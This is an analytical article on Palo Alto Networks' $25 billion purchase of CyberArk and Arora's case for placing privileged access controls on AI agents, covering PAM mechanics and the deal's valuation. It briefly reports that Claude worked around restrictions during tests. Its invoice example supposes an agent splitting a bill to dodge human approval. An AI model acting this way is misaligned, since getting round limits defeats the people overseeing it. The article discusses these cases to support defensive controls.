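# Nikesh Arora on AI agents, machine identities and the purchase of CyberArk

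## Identity security, CyberArk and Palo Alto Networks before the deal

Nikesh Arora, chairman and chief executive of the American security company Palo Alto Networks, expects AI agents (AI systems that use software tools and accounts to carry out tasks with little or no step-by-step supervision) to greatly increase the number of software identities inside companies. In *A Letter from Chairman and CEO Nikesh Arora*, he argued that companies will have to control every agent as strictly as they control their most powerful administrators, and that a large, established supplier of such controls is best placed to provide them.

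Arora wrote the letter to explain the purchase of CyberArk, an Israeli identity security company. Palo Alto Networks (2025) announced on 30 July 2025 that it would pay about $25 billion for the company in cash and shares. According to Reddick, in *Palo Alto Networks to acquire identity security provider CyberArk*, the only bigger cybersecurity deal that year was Google's $32 billion agreement to buy the cloud security start-up Wiz. Palo Alto Networks (2026) completed the purchase on 11 February 2026. On 12 May, Palo Alto Networks (2026) introduced Idira, the name it has used since then for the former CyberArk business.

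### Identities, credentials and permissions

In computing, an identity is the record a system uses to recognise a person, program or device and decide what it may do. The *Glossary* of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a digital identity as a set of attributes that "uniquely describes a subject within a given context". One employee can therefore have several identities, such as a payroll account, an email account and an account on the sales database, each with its own rights.

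A credential is a secret that proves an identity, such as the password to that payroll account. Keys, tokens and digital certificates also prove identities. NIST uses the word more narrowly, for the record that links an identity to whatever its owner logs in with, but people in security mostly mean the secret itself, as does Arora when he talks about "credential theft".

Machine identities belong to software or devices. A program that copies a shop's sales figures into a database every night has to log in with its own account and key, much as a person would. Nobody is there to type the key, so programmers sometimes write it into the code, where it may stay for years. Amy Blackshaw, who runs identity marketing at Palo Alto Networks, says in The Enterprise AI Show's *Agents Are Identities Too* (2026) that attackers often succeed with these keys. Palo Alto Networks sponsors the show.

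Logging in involves two separate decisions. Authentication establishes who the user is, through something they know (a password), something they have (a phone) or something they are (a fingerprint). Authorization determines what that user may do. A bank clerk and the bank's database administrator may pass the same login check, but only the administrator can delete the customer table.

Arora's complaint about the identity business rests on this difference. On the investor call of 30 July 2025, he compared ordinary identity products to an office badge, which opens the front door but leaves no record of what its holder does inside (Palo Alto Networks, 2025). The comparison slightly understates what those products do, since most of them also decide which applications a person may open, but they largely don't cover what happens within each application.

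Blackshaw divides the market into three branches. Access management, usually called identity and access management (IAM), covers the whole workforce and checks who is logging in and which applications they may use. Privileged access management (PAM) puts stricter controls on accounts that can do serious damage. Identity governance is the periodic review of who holds which rights, so that someone who moved from accounting to sales two years ago can no longer approve payments. Managers commonly work through long lists of these rights every quarter. Blackshaw calls the reviews painful and error-prone, and her employer sells software to automate them.

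The boundaries between the branches are loose. On the call, Arora added machine identity and AI agents as separate categories and put the number of suppliers at about 100. In his letter, he estimated the whole market at $29 billion.

### How privileged access management works

The fullest public description of PAM at work is *Privileged Account Management for the Financial Services Sector*, in which Waltermire, Conroy and colleagues (2018) describe three working systems they built from commercial products at a NIST laboratory. The paper begins with a company that has no such system. Several administrators know the password to one powerful account on the company's directory, the central list of users and their rights. One of them logs in to add an account for a new application and makes a mistake. The logs record that the shared account made the change but don't identify the person using it,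 so a manager has to search the records and interview the administrators one by one.

With a PAM system in place, the same job runs as follows.

1. The administrator logs in to the PAM system instead of the directory, with a username, a password and a one-time code from a phone.
2. The administrator asks for a session on the directory. The PAM system compares the request with rules that the company has written beforehand, and offers only the machines on which that person may work. A rule can also limit the length of a session, for example to four hours.
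3. If the rules allow the session, the PAM system takes the directory's current password out of a secure store, the vault, and uses it to open the connection. The administrator works through an intermediary server and does not need to know the password.
4. The intermediary server can record the session, including each command. It also sends a log to the company's monitoring software, which can alert a manager to unusual activity.
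5. When the session ends, the PAM system changes the password. Anyone who managed to copy the old one now holds a useless string of characters.

Approval in the second step is usually automatic, based on a written rule, but a company can require a person to check. Waltermire and colleagues give the example of a corporate social media account, where a second employee reviews each post before it goes out. Changing the password after every session is also optional, and only one of the two systems they describe did so.

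In another of the three systems, the administrator used a personal account with ordinary rights instead of a shared account. The PAM system raised those rights on one machine for a fixed time, then lowered them again. This is an early form of just-in-time access, meaning permission that a system grants for one task and withdraws when the task ends. It is relevant to Arora's argument because an account that has no special rights for most of the day is much less useful to a thief.

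NIST stopped work on the draft by Waltermire and colleagues in July 2022, and the laboratory used no CyberArk products, but CyberArk's system uses the same method. NAND Research's *Research Note* describes its vaults, strict access rules, tamper-proof logs and automatic replacement of credentials after use, and CyberArk's annual report lists products named Enterprise Password Vault and Privileged Session Manager. The draft also allowed for applications as users of a PAM system. The idea of extending these controls to software therefore predates 2025, even if most companies still thought of PAM as something for administrators.

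Arora says privileged access management (PAM) was long limited to administrators because of its cost. He told investors that CyberArk's products covered about 8 million privileged users, and that he had asked himself why the number could not be 100 million. Twenty years ago, he said, privileged access cost far more to deliver than ordinary identity checks, so companies bought it only for their "crown jewels". NAND Research also names cost as the historical limit. Arora claims in his letter that a company can now deploy PAM for the same cost as identity and access management (IAM). But he gives no prices there, and the plan to sell PAM for every employee and every machine depends on that claim.

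Cost was probably not the only obstacle. Waltermire and colleagues recommend that privileged users do their sensitive work on a dedicated computer without email or web browsing. A bank can ask that of forty administrators but hardly of forty thousand employees. They also stress that the PAM system has to stay available, and they include a route for emergency access, because administrators who depend on a vault for their passwords cannot easily work when it is down. The more people and programs a company puts behind the system, the more work an outage disrupts. Cheaper software does not remove either difficulty, although temporarily raising an account's rights is less of a burden than routing every session through an intermediary.

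### CyberArk

CyberArk started in Israel in 1999, and NAND Research credits it with pioneering the PAM market. For years it concentrated on the accounts of IT staff, according to Globes' *$20b CyberArk becomes Israel's second most valuable co*. It listed on Nasdaq in 2014, when it had about 1,550 customers. By the end of 2023 it had more than 8,800, and its yearly revenue had grown from $103 million to more than $750 million. In 2024 the research firm Gartner named CyberArk a leader in its ranking of PAM suppliers for the sixth time in a row.

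By then the company was moving beyond privileged accounts. In 2024 it paid $1.54 billion for Venafi, an American company whose software manages machine identities, such as the certificates servers use to prove to one another that they are genuine. It then bought Zilla, a specialist in identity governance. CTech, an Israeli business news site, reported the Zilla purchase together with CyberArk's 2024 results, in which revenue rose by a third to $1 billion.

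CyberArk had products in all three branches of the market, and in machine identity as well, before Arora made his offer. Matt Cohen, its chief executive, told investors on the July call that every identity, human or machine, needs "the right level of privileged controls". Providing those controls was CyberArk's own plan for growth. Palo Alto Networks could add money, a much larger sales force and a reason for urgency, which was the arrival of AI agents. CyberArk's standing was still uneven because it had a long record in PAM but had entered the rest of the market more recently.

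### Palo Alto Networks under Arora

Palo Alto Networks became known for its firewalls, which filter traffic between a company's network and the outside world. Since Arora became chief executive in 2018, it has moved into several related markets. It now sells cloud-based network security for staff who work away from the office (known as SASE), software that detects attacks on laptops and servers, a system called XSIAM that gathers a company's security alerts and helps analysts respond to them, and a secure web browser for businesses.

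Arora says these moves followed the rule that the best time to enter a market is at its "inflection point", when a change in technology or working habits leads customers to reconsider what they buy. For SASE, that change was the shift to hybrid work. The company bought into the market for protecting laptops and other devices before that market moved towards software that combines signals from many sources, and it bought a browser before other companies began building browsers for use with AI.

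Arora then decides what to buy. If the change calls for an entirely new approach, he has usually preferred a small company because he expects newcomers to displace the older suppliers. Palo Alto Networks then develops the start-up's technology further and sells it through its own sales force. According to CRN's *Palo Alto Networks CEO*, it made at least 17 acquisitions in the seven years before the CyberArk deal, and none cost more than $800 million. CyberArk cost $25 billion, more than thirty times as much as any of them.

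This record gives the rule some support, but the evidence comes mostly from Arora, who picked the examples. His letter mentions no market that the company entered too early or misjudged, and it gives outsiders no way to tell when an inflection point has arrived. In the letter he says that Palo Alto Networks leads the industry in SASE, but on the call of the same day he said "we believe we're number two". Second place in a large market is a good result for a former firewall maker and is consistent with the rule, but it does not show that the timing was the cause.

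The acquisitions also serve a broader strategy that Arora calls platformization, in which customers replace many of their security products with a few integrated ones from Palo Alto Networks. Large companies often run dozens of products from different suppliers, each with its own console and alerts, and their staff have to piece the information together. A login from an unfamiliar country, a strange file on a laptop and a burst of outgoing traffic may each look harmless, but software that holds all three records can connect them sooner. The strategy also benefits Palo Alto Networks commercially, because a customer who buys five kinds of protection from one supplier spends more with it and finds it harder to leave.

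Identity was the large gap in this range. In its *2025 Annual Report & Proxy Statement* (2025), Palo Alto Networks listed the parts of the platform it was assembling, from network security to security operations, "and soon Identity Security". Investors had been asking Arora for seven years why the company stayed out of identity. On an earnings call on 18 August 2025, he said he had not believed identity was at an inflection point until he saw AI agents emerge and companies adopt AI on a large scale, according to excerpts filed by Palo Alto Networks (2025).

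When the deal was announced in July, Arora said that the moment for identity security "is now". He was less definite in August, when he expected the market to turn "in the next 12 to 24 months", between August 2026 and August 2027. By that estimate, he was buying before the market changed. He also departed from his habit of buying start-ups, because he thought established identity suppliers would keep their customers. Both decisions depend on how AI agents affect demand for privileged access.

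## Why Arora wants every AI agent treated as a privileged user

In the shareholder letter and on the July 2025 call, Arora argued that every AI agent should be treated as a privileged user. Palo Alto Networks published a transcript of the call.

1. An AI agent needs permissions and access to carry out a task.
2. Agents will work unsupervised and can act unpredictably. One might get into systems it has no right to enter, or expose credentials.
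3. A login check gives a company no information about what happens afterwards, which was the point of Arora's comparison with an office badge.
4. Companies should therefore put privileged controls on every agent.

Nearly everyone accepts that AI agents need access to accounts. The analyst Zeus Kerravala gives an example in SiliconANGLE's *Palo Alto Networks bolsters Its AI play with acquisition of CyberArk* (2025). A traveller asks an airline's agent to rebook a flight, then the hotel, hire car and dinner reservation. The agent then needs access to accounts at several companies, and it is unclear whom the traveller should trust with the passwords.

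An unsupervised program that copies a shop's sales figures every night repeats the same steps, so a programmer can list in advance exactly what access it needs. An AI agent chooses its steps as it works, and the same request can lead to different steps on different days. This makes it hard to list the access it needs, and a company in a hurry will probably grant too much. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in October 2026 that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

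Arora's argument is weakest where he applies it to every agent. Whether an account is privileged depends on the damage it can do, and an unsupervised agent may be able to do very little. If an agent summarises public news articles for a marketing department and has access to nothing else, a vault and session recordings would cost money and protect almost nothing. In the press release on the deal, part of Palo Alto Networks' *Form 8-K* (2025), Arora asked for the milder "right level of privilege controls" for each identity. Under that standard, the news agent would get light controls and an agent that moves money would get heavy ones. This standard follows from his premises, unlike the blanket rule he gave investors on the call.

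Arora also told investors that a supplier that protects agents has to protect people and machines too, with the same permissions and the same records, because over time it will be impossible to separate the three. Suppose an employee asks an agent for a sales report, and the agent uses a machine account to query the database. If three systems each record part of this activity, an investigator has to match their records by hand.

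There is some evidence that fragmented tools cause delays. Security managers surveyed for Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Identity Security Landscape* (2026) put the average delay at 12 hours per identity-related incident. The company's own investigators needed evidence from at least two sources in 87% of more than 750 incidents in 2025. These figures support joining up the records, but products from different suppliers can also exchange records through common standards. Forrester's *Palo Alto Networks Enters The Identity Security Market* lists a commitment to such standards among the selling points of CyberArk's smaller rivals. Palo Alto Networks concedes that "vendor consolidation often reduces logos without reducing fragmentation".

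### The figures behind the argument

Arora wrote in his letter that machines outnumber people in companies by an estimated 80 to 1. He named no source, but the investor slides credit CyberArk, the company he was buying. The figure comes from a survey of 2,600 security decision makers at organisations with at least 500 employees, carried out by the market research firm Vanson Bourne. CyberArk's press release *Machine Identities Outnumber Humans by More Than 80 to 1* (2025) gives the exact result as 82 machine identities per human. It also describes machine identities as mostly unknown and uncontrolled within organisations, so a lot of respondents must have been estimating a number their employers had never counted.

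Palo Alto Networks was still citing a ratio of "more than 80 to 1" between machine and human identities when it completed the purchase. The 2026 survey of 2,930 respondents put the ratio at 109 to 1, including 79 AI agents, which leaves 30 other machine identities per human. Unless a large part of the 82 in 2025 were already agents, the number of other machine identities per human fell by more than half in a year, although respondents in 2025 had expected machine identities to double. It seems more likely that people changed what they counted, so the two ratios are a poor measure of growth.

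The 2026 total also counts more than agents. It includes service accounts, secrets, certificates, tokens and the identities of running programs. A single program with an account, a certificate and a token could count three times, even though certificates and tokens are usually defined as credentials rather than identities. Some of the agents only summarise meetings. Respondents also expected human identities to grow by 56% over the next 12 months, far faster than companies normally hire, even allowing for employees with several accounts.

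The claim that machine identities outnumber people is much better supported than the exact ratio. Help Net Security's *Identity security planning for 2026 is shifting under pressure* covers a survey by ManageEngine, another software supplier, of 515 identity and security leaders in the United States and Canada. Machine identities outnumbered people by wide margins at most of their organisations too. That is enough to support Arora's argument about scale. But the share of identities with powerful access matters more for his rule about "every" agent, and in CyberArk's own survey only 42% of machine identities had privileged or sensitive access.

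Arora's other main figure is harder to defend. On the call he said that credential theft drives 88% of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock or steal data and demand payment. The investor slides give the figure as 88% of "attacks", and the letter gives it as "nearly 90% of breaches involving stolen or mismanaged credentials". The slides cite Verizon, an American telecoms company that publishes a yearly study of security breaches.

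Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2025) does give an 88% figure for stolen credentials, but only for "basic web application attacks", its term for simple break-ins to websites and online services. These made up 1,387 of the 12,195 breaches in the study, or about 11%. Verizon calls the use of stolen credentials the "defining action" of this category, so a high percentage is almost inevitable.

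For ransomware, Verizon found that compromised credentials, exploited software flaws and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files) together featured in only about 42% of breaches. The highest figure that supports Arora is 54%, from Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2025). It is the share of ransomware victims named publicly by their attackers whose web domains appeared in collections of stolen credentials. Verizon says only that attackers could have used those credentials. The summary also reports that 88% of breaches at small and medium-sized businesses involved ransomware. Someone may have conflated the two figures.

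Excluding employees' mistakes and misuse by insiders, 22% of breaches began with stolen credentials, which was still the most common way in, just ahead of software flaws at 20%. The 22% figure probably understates the role of credentials, because phishing, at about 15%, often ends with a stolen password, and investigators cannot always find out where a password came from. Adding phishing brings the total to about 37%, which is a serious problem but less than half of what Arora claimed.

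In the next edition, the share of breaches that began with credential abuse fell to 13%, while the share that began with software flaws rose to 31%, according to Underhill's *2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026). This was the first time in the study's 19 years that stolen credentials were not the most common starting point, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Companies stepped up their repairs of such flaws in 2025 but still fell behind attackers, according to Security Point Break's *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon’s 2026 DBIR* (2026). An attacker who gets in through a software flaw never faces the login check. Privileged controls can still limit what that attacker reaches next, so Arora's case for watching what happens after entry still holds, but the number he used to show its urgency does not.

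### An agent that pays invoices

A furniture maker might use an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent would read invoices from an inbox, compare each one with the purchase order and send the payment through the company's accounting system.

In the simplest set-up, an engineer creates an account for the agent with a key that never expires. Nobody knows in advance which suppliers will send invoices, so the account can pay anyone. It can also add suppliers and change their bank details. The engineer leaves the key in a configuration file, and a copy ends up in a public code repository. Verizon found that companies took a median of 94 days to deal with leaked secrets discovered in repositories on GitHub, a site for storing code. During that time, anyone who finds the key can use it without going through the agent.

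With just-in-time access, the agent has no permission to pay anyone while it is idle. When an invoice for $8,200 of oak arrives, the payment goes like this.

1. The agent proves its identity to the access system and asks for permission to pay this invoice.
2. The access system compares the request with the purchase order and the company's rules. The supplier must already be on file, and a person has to approve any payment above $10,000.
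3. The access system issues a token that allows one payment of $8,200 to the oak supplier's existing bank account and expires after five minutes.
4. The agent pays, the token stops working, and the log shows which agent paid which invoice.

| What goes wrong | Permanent key | Access for one task |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the credential used for payment | The thief can add a false supplier and pay it until someone cancels the key | The thief can pay the oak supplier what it is owed, within five minutes |
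| A thief takes control of the agent | The thief can do the same from inside the company | The thief can request payments, but only to suppliers on file and against real orders |
| The agent believes a forged notice of new bank details | It changes the supplier's record, and later payments go to the forger too | It cannot change the record |

Most of the protection comes from the token's narrow scope. A token with full payment rights would be dangerous even if it lasted only five minutes, because software can send hundreds of payments in that time. Someone has to write good rules, and the accounting system must be able to enforce a limit on a single payment. The agent also needs a lasting way to prove its identity when it requests a token. A thief may try to steal that credential instead, although it would only let the thief request tokens.

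Few companies work this way yet, even for people. In Palo Alto Networks' 2026 survey, respondents said they handled on average 39% of privileged access through just-in-time permissions or a similar method without standing rights. Earlier CyberArk research found that only 1% of organisations had fully adopted just-in-time privileged access. Agents that make payments add another difficulty, because a code sent to a phone works best as a safeguard when a person has to read it. Biometric Update's *Palo Alto Networks launches Idira for human, machine and AI identities* mentions an International Monetary Fund paper warning that such agents expose gaps in banks' customer identity checks and in multifactor authentication.

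### Where identity controls run out

Even the careful version of the invoice agent can do harm with access it rightly holds. Suppose a manager tells it to clear the backlog by the end of the month, and one $15,000 invoice needs a person's approval. The agent could split the bill into two payments of $7,500, both below the limit and both to a known supplier against a real order. The access system would work as designed and allow both payments, even though no person had approved the bill. A better rule would add up payments on the same order, but somebody has to think of that beforehand.

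Wilson (2026), in *AI agent security goes beyond access*, reports similar concerns from Krista Case, an analyst at theCUBE Research, who spoke at an event of the identity company Okta in September 2026. Case regards agents as a new kind of insider risk, a term security teams use for employees who misuse legitimate access. She thinks agents may be a bigger long-term threat than attackers who use AI. She points out that a kill switch cancels an agent's authority and prevents further actions, but does not reverse changes the agent has already made or stop work it has started in other systems. A kill switch would therefore not recover the furniture maker's money.

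Delegation makes such mistakes harder to trace. Suppose a purchasing agent has the invoice agent pay a deposit, and the invoice agent has a third agent convert the money into euros. The third agent's log shows a valid request from a known agent, but it may not show which employee wanted the deposit or whether that employee had the right to order it. An agent with few rights could also use one with more rights to do what it isn't allowed to do itself. Case wants a named person to be responsible for each agent, and wants each agent's permissions to fit its task rather than match all of its user's permissions. Both would help, but only if every agent along the chain passes on a reliable record of who requested what.

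Such records were still immature when Arora announced the deal. Forrester judged then that logging, lineage (the chain of steps behind an action) and provenance (where a request or piece of data came from) were not yet fully developed in the two main protocols for agents. These are MCP, which connects AI models to tools and data, and A2A, which lets agents communicate with one another. Agent technology has moved quickly since then, but company practice was still behind in 2026. In Palo Alto Networks' survey, fewer than half of organisations monitored their agents' behaviour or had a process for revoking agents' credentials, while 91% of respondents believed they could quickly contain a compromised agent.

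Turnover is another difficulty. Forrester expects large numbers of identities to appear for one part of a job and then vanish. A quarterly review of access rights is no use for an identity that exists for forty seconds. The company has to approve whole types of agent in advance and leave individual decisions to software, so a mistake in one rule applies to thousands of agents at once. It can also control only the agents it knows about. According to Wilson, Case described an asset management company that found about 13,000 agents on its systems and considered only 1,000 of them valid. Privileged controls on those 1,000 would not have covered the other 12,000.

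### How much of this the industry accepts

CyberArk's competitors accept most of Arora's premises. Okta, best known for access management, offers to find a company's agents, establish what each can do, monitor what it does and respond when something goes wrong. Like Arora, Okta assumes that a login check is not enough. Delinea, a direct rival of CyberArk in privileged access, reaches a similar view in its *2026 Identity Security Report* (2026). In its survey, 82% of respondents were very confident that they could discover their non-human identities, but only 30% checked how those identities were used in real time. Delinea concludes that companies may be adopting agents without modernising the controls they need.

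All of these companies sell identity products, so their agreement is weak evidence that the danger is as large as they say. Forrester, which doesn't sell any, also expects agents to need just-in-time access, as well as privileged credentials to reach company data. But it calls identity "one of the pillars" of agent security, which allows for other safeguards, such as limits on what an agent's software can do and tests of how it behaves.

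Most customers agree with Arora in principle but don't act accordingly. In the 2026 survey by Palo Alto Networks, 90% said that agents should have only the access they need. But only 15% chose a definition of privileged identity in their organisation that covers any machine identity with access to sensitive data. The most common choice, at 39%, was administrators with the highest levels of access. Arora can read this as a large, unserved market. That market is equally open to Okta and Delinea, so a company that agrees with him about agents could still buy its controls from either.

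## Why Arora bought an established company, and whether the price was justified

Arora expects the established suppliers to win the market for agent controls because customers are afraid to replace their identity systems. On the July 2025 call, the Morgan Stanley analyst Keith Weiss asked why a record of buying start-ups should reassure investors about a purchase this large. Arora replied that customers are "petrified" of replacing these systems because they don't know what is connected to what, according to the transcript from Palo Alto Networks. For example, a hospital that switches off its old login system may discover that a laboratory machine depended on it only when the machine stops working.

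Arora said that newcomers pushed out the older suppliers in laptop protection, so it made sense to buy a newcomer there. But he expects identity customers to stay with a supplier that can move them gradually to new technology. In his letter, he named the large suppliers of privileged access management (PAM) as the best placed and called CyberArk "by far" the leader in technology.

Eric Heath, an analyst at KeyBanc Capital Markets, agreed that newcomers are unlikely to disrupt identity, but he thought this also counted against Palo Alto Networks. He pointed out that Okta, Microsoft and SailPoint are just as entrenched in login checks and identity governance, according to Benzinga's *Palo Alto Networks Downgraded On Strategic Concerns Post CyberArk Deal*. CyberArk will therefore probably keep its existing users, but most other employees already log in through another company's system. CyberArk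 could sell its controls on top of that system, so customers wouldn't have to replace it, but they would have to pay two suppliers.

Arora's argument is also weaker for agents than for people. A new agent has no old identity system to replace, so a start-up can compete to supply its first one. Calcalist's *Why Palo Alto’s mega-deal isn’t cheering investors* gives the example of Noma, an Israeli company less than three years old that had just raised $100 million to manage the identities of AI agents. Arora answers that agents, people and machines will need the same controls, which would favour a supplier that already handles people and machines.

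Arora was interested in CyberArk before he began citing AI agents as a reason to buy it. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Form S-4 Registration Statement* (2025), he asked Udi Mokady, CyberArk's founder and executive chairman, about a possible deal on 2 May 2023, and Mokady turned him down. Arora later said he had not believed identity was at an inflection point until he saw agents emerge. One informal conversation doesn't show that he would have bought the company in 2023, but agents were probably not his only reason for wanting it.

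### From 8 million users to 100 million

Keeping CyberArk's customers would not be enough to justify the $25 billion price. Arora also wants to make privileged controls cheaper so that they spread from 8 million users to 100 million or more. He told investors that "it doesn't matter what we paid" if he can do that.

He said on the call that a typical CyberArk customer has 500 to 2,000 people on the system out of tens of thousands of employees. Palo Alto Networks' investor slides give CyberArk 10,000 customers, which works out at about 800 users each. To reach 100 million users, those customers would need an average of 10,000 each, and many probably don't employ that many people. Palo Alto Networks would therefore also have to sell CyberArk's products to its own customers, who numbered more than 70,000.

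The arithmetic below is only illustrative. It uses four times CyberArk's revenue for the second quarter of 2025, which was $328 million according to NAND Research. Some of that revenue came from products for machine identities, so the true figure per privileged user is lower.

| | 8 million users | 100 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price per user | $3,125 | $250 |
| Yearly revenue per user, if total revenue stays the same | $164 | $13 |

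Palo Alto Networks would have to charge 100 million users an average of more than $13 a year to earn more than CyberArk already did, even though the purchase price of $250 per user looks modest. At $25 a year, revenue would nearly double to $2.5 billion. But employers of the 8 million existing users will ask for the lower price as soon as they hear of it, so Palo Alto Networks could lose revenue from them well before it has signed up the other 92 million.

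Arora was inconsistent about how far prices had already come down. In the letter he put the cost of PAM level with that of ordinary access management, but on the call that day he spoke of a lower price that he and CyberArk still had to "unlock". The two statements may be compatible, because the slides compare the "cost to serve", which is what the supplier spends. If that cost has fallen but the price hasn't, Palo Alto Networks can afford to cut prices.

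Heath reported that some large customers of Palo Alto Networks had found CyberArk too expensive and now hoped to pay less, which suggests that price was holding customers back. But CyberArk had no operating profit to absorb a price cut. Its operating loss grew from $66.5 million in 2023 to $93.5 million in 2024, according to NAND Research, partly because it was investing in its move to the cloud.

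Zeus Kerravala, the analyst who supported the deal in SiliconANGLE, also thinks the price will not matter if the purchase transforms the company. He cites the chip company Nvidia, which agreed to buy the networking company Mellanox for almost $7 billion in 2019 and could, he says, have paid twice as much. He is right about Mellanox, but he chose the example after it had succeeded. A buyer has to set the price before knowing how the purchase will turn out, and overpaying leaves less money for other purchases even when the deal works.

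### What Palo Alto Networks agreed to pay

Palo Alto Networks offered $45 in cash and 2.2005 of its own shares for each CyberArk share. In its announcement, the company valued its shares at $196.66, their average price over the ten trading days to 25 July 2025, which made the share part of the offer worth $432.75 and the whole offer $477.75. That was a premium of about 26% over CyberArk's average price of $380.17 for the same days.

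The offer included a fixed number of Palo Alto Networks shares, so its value rose and fell with that company's share price. Each $10 drop in the price lowered the offer by $22 per CyberArk share. The agreement gave CyberArk no right to withdraw if the price fell.

| Date in 2025 | Palo Alto Networks share | Value of the offer | Above CyberArk's $380.17 average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average to 25 July | $196.66 | $477.75 | 26% |
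| 28 July, close | $204.50 | $495.00 | 30% |
| 30 July, during trading | $183.26 | $448.26 | 18% |
| 31 July, during trading | $173.83 | $427.51 | 12% |

CyberArk's board valued the offer using share prices from 28 July, the last full trading day before news of the talks leaked. On that basis, the offer was worth about $26 billion, a 29% premium over CyberArk's closing price of $382.91. The value given in the announcement for the same terms was $25 billion. According to CyberArk, its shareholders later approved the sale with about 99.8% support.

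The two sides settled on $495 a share after hard bargaining. Arora opened on 1 July with an all-share offer worth $457.99. CyberArk asked for $525, and by 10 July Arora had raised his offer to $495. On 27 July he cut it to $475.21 because share prices had moved, and CyberArk told its advisers to stop work. Palo Alto Networks restored the $495 offer the next day. Calcalist's *Palo Alto’s $25 billion CyberArk deal nearly collapsed before it closed* reports that Arora was hurrying because he feared that competitors might step in. None were bidding, and CyberArk's board had decided not to approach any because it feared a leak and doubted that anyone else would pay more.

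Analysts often judge a software company's price by dividing it by yearly revenue. The $25 billion price was about 25 times CyberArk's 2024 revenue of about $1 billion. It was about 19 times the company's revenue for the second quarter of 2025 multiplied by four, or $1.31 billion, which is within the range of 18 to 20 that Forrester calculated. The newer revenue figure better reflects what Palo Alto Networks was buying, although part of the growth between the two figures came from CyberArk's purchase of Venafi in late 2024.

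Both multiples are high. Qatalyst Partners, the bank that advised CyberArk, compared the deal with 75 earlier purchases of public companies, which Palo Alto Networks lists in its filing. CyberArk's board put the $495 offer at 17.8 times expected revenue for the next 12 months. Of those deals, only Salesforce's 2020 purchase of the messaging company Slack had a higher multiple, at 29. In 2022, the investment firm Thoma Bravo bought two identity companies at much lower multiples, 13.3 for SailPoint and 8 for Ping.

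Qatalyst also estimated CyberArk's value in five ways, and $495 was above the whole range in four of them. The fifth, based on CyberArk's future cash flows, gave a range of $310 to $523 a share. It relied on a forecast by CyberArk's managers that revenue would grow from $1.35 billion in 2025 to $3.78 billion in 2031. Qatalyst concluded that the price was fair to CyberArk's shareholders, but they benefit from a high price, so its opinion doesn't show that the price was fair to the buyer's shareholders.

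The managers' forecast offers a rough test of how much growth Palo Alto Networks needed to justify the price. Qatalyst considered 8 to 14 times revenue normal for comparable companies. At ten times, a price of $25 billion requires $2.5 billion of revenue. The managers expected $2.41 billion in 2028 and $2.83 billion in 2029, without any help from Palo Alto Networks. On those figures, Arora paid in advance for three to four years of growth. To justify that, he needs CyberArk to keep growing at close to 20% a year for several years, or the merger to bring in sales that CyberArk would not have made alone, but he doesn't need 100 million users. Palo Alto Networks did not expect the deal to raise its free cash flow per share until the fiscal year ending in July 2028.

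### The fall in the share price

The *Wall Street Journal* reported the talks during trading on 29 July 2025. Palo Alto Networks shares had closed at $204.50 the day before. On 30 July, when the company announced the deal, they were down 5.4% at $183.26, according to Interactive Investor's *Palo Alto sees significant synergies from USD25 billion Cyberark deal* (2025). On 31 July they lost another 5% and traded at $173.83, 15% below their 28 July close. Two analysts had downgraded the shares, and the S&P 500 fell only 0.4% that day, according to finanzen.at's *Why Palo Alto Networks Stock Plummeted by More Than 5% Today* (2025). Calcalist put the fall at 17% by the end of the week, probably counting from before the leak.

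Dilution explains only a small part of the fall in Palo Alto Networks' share price. CyberArk's shareholders were to receive new shares amounting to about 14% of Palo Alto Networks, which is close to the size of the fall. But existing shareholders would own a smaller part of a larger business that included CyberArk, so they would lose only if Palo Alto Networks paid more than CyberArk was worth to it.

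Calcalist's figures imply that Palo Alto Networks was worth about $139 billion before the leak. The premium on CyberArk came to almost $6 billion. If investors had valued CyberArk at its old market price and expected no benefit from the merger, Palo Alto's shares should have fallen by roughly 4%. Dilution alone could explain a 15% fall only if CyberArk were worth almost nothing.

Most of the fall therefore had other causes. Weiss told Arora that investors were probably worried about the size of the purchase and the risk of mishandling it. Some may also have wondered why a company already growing well on its own would need such a deal. Traders often buy shares in the company being sold and bet against the buyer's, which temporarily lowers the buyer's share price whatever the merits of the deal.

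### The critics and the replies

Heath downgraded Palo Alto Networks from buy to neutral on 31 July because of four concerns. He saw little connection between identity and the company's main business in network security and security operations. He thought customers would rather buy identity products from an independent specialist. He also thought the purchase lacked the advantages of Arora's earlier moves into new markets, such as an early start or a wave of customers replacing old products. Finally, customers and partners had told KeyBanc that Palo Alto Networks was pricing more aggressively, which made Heath doubt the demand for its existing products.

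Arora answered the first concern by telling Weiss that CyberArk's products did not overlap with his own, so the two companies' teams would have no reason to fight over them. The lack of overlap makes the merger easier to carry out, but it also gives customers less reason to buy the products together. Forrester noted that CyberArk's buyers work in identity teams, while the users of Cortex, the Palo Alto Networks range for security operations, work in teams that hunt for attacks. These teams usually have separate budgets. In Forrester's research, bundle discounts and the convenience of a single supplier were the least important reasons for choosing a security platform. Ease of integration was among the most important, and both companies still had unfinished work from earlier acquisitions.

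*KeyBanc downgrades Palo Alto Networks on CyberArk acquisition concerns* (2025) quotes the analysts' view that customers will prefer a vendor "solely focused on identity". Arora said on the call that customers could buy identity security without XSIAM, his system for handling security alerts. When the purchase closed, Palo Alto Networks promised to keep selling CyberArk's products as a standalone platform. This protects customers who use other companies' firewalls, but CyberArk is no longer an independent company.

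Palo Alto Networks already offered identity protection through a partnership with Okta, an independent specialist. On 15 July 2025, about two weeks before the CyberArk announcement, the two companies expanded the partnership, which served nearly 2,000 joint customers (Okta and Palo Alto Networks, 2025). Their products could now exchange warnings, end a suspicious session and cut off a user's access. Lawyers for Palo Alto Networks had sent CyberArk a draft merger agreement on 14 July. The partnership weakens the case for owning an identity company, because customers were getting some of the same benefits without a merger. Owning CyberArk should allow closer integration, but it also made Palo Alto Networks a competitor of Okta.

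Calcalist asked why Arora had not bought Okta, which had higher revenue and a lower valuation. Okta traded at 5.1 times its expected 2026 revenue, while the $495 offer valued CyberArk at about 16 times its managers' forecast for that year. Arora thinks login checks, which are Okta's main business, are the part of identity that has failed, and he wanted CyberArk because it had the longest record in stricter controls. That explains why he preferred CyberArk, but not why it was worth three times as much for each dollar of revenue. Forrester had also noticed Okta moving into privileged access, so the gap between the two companies' products was narrowing.

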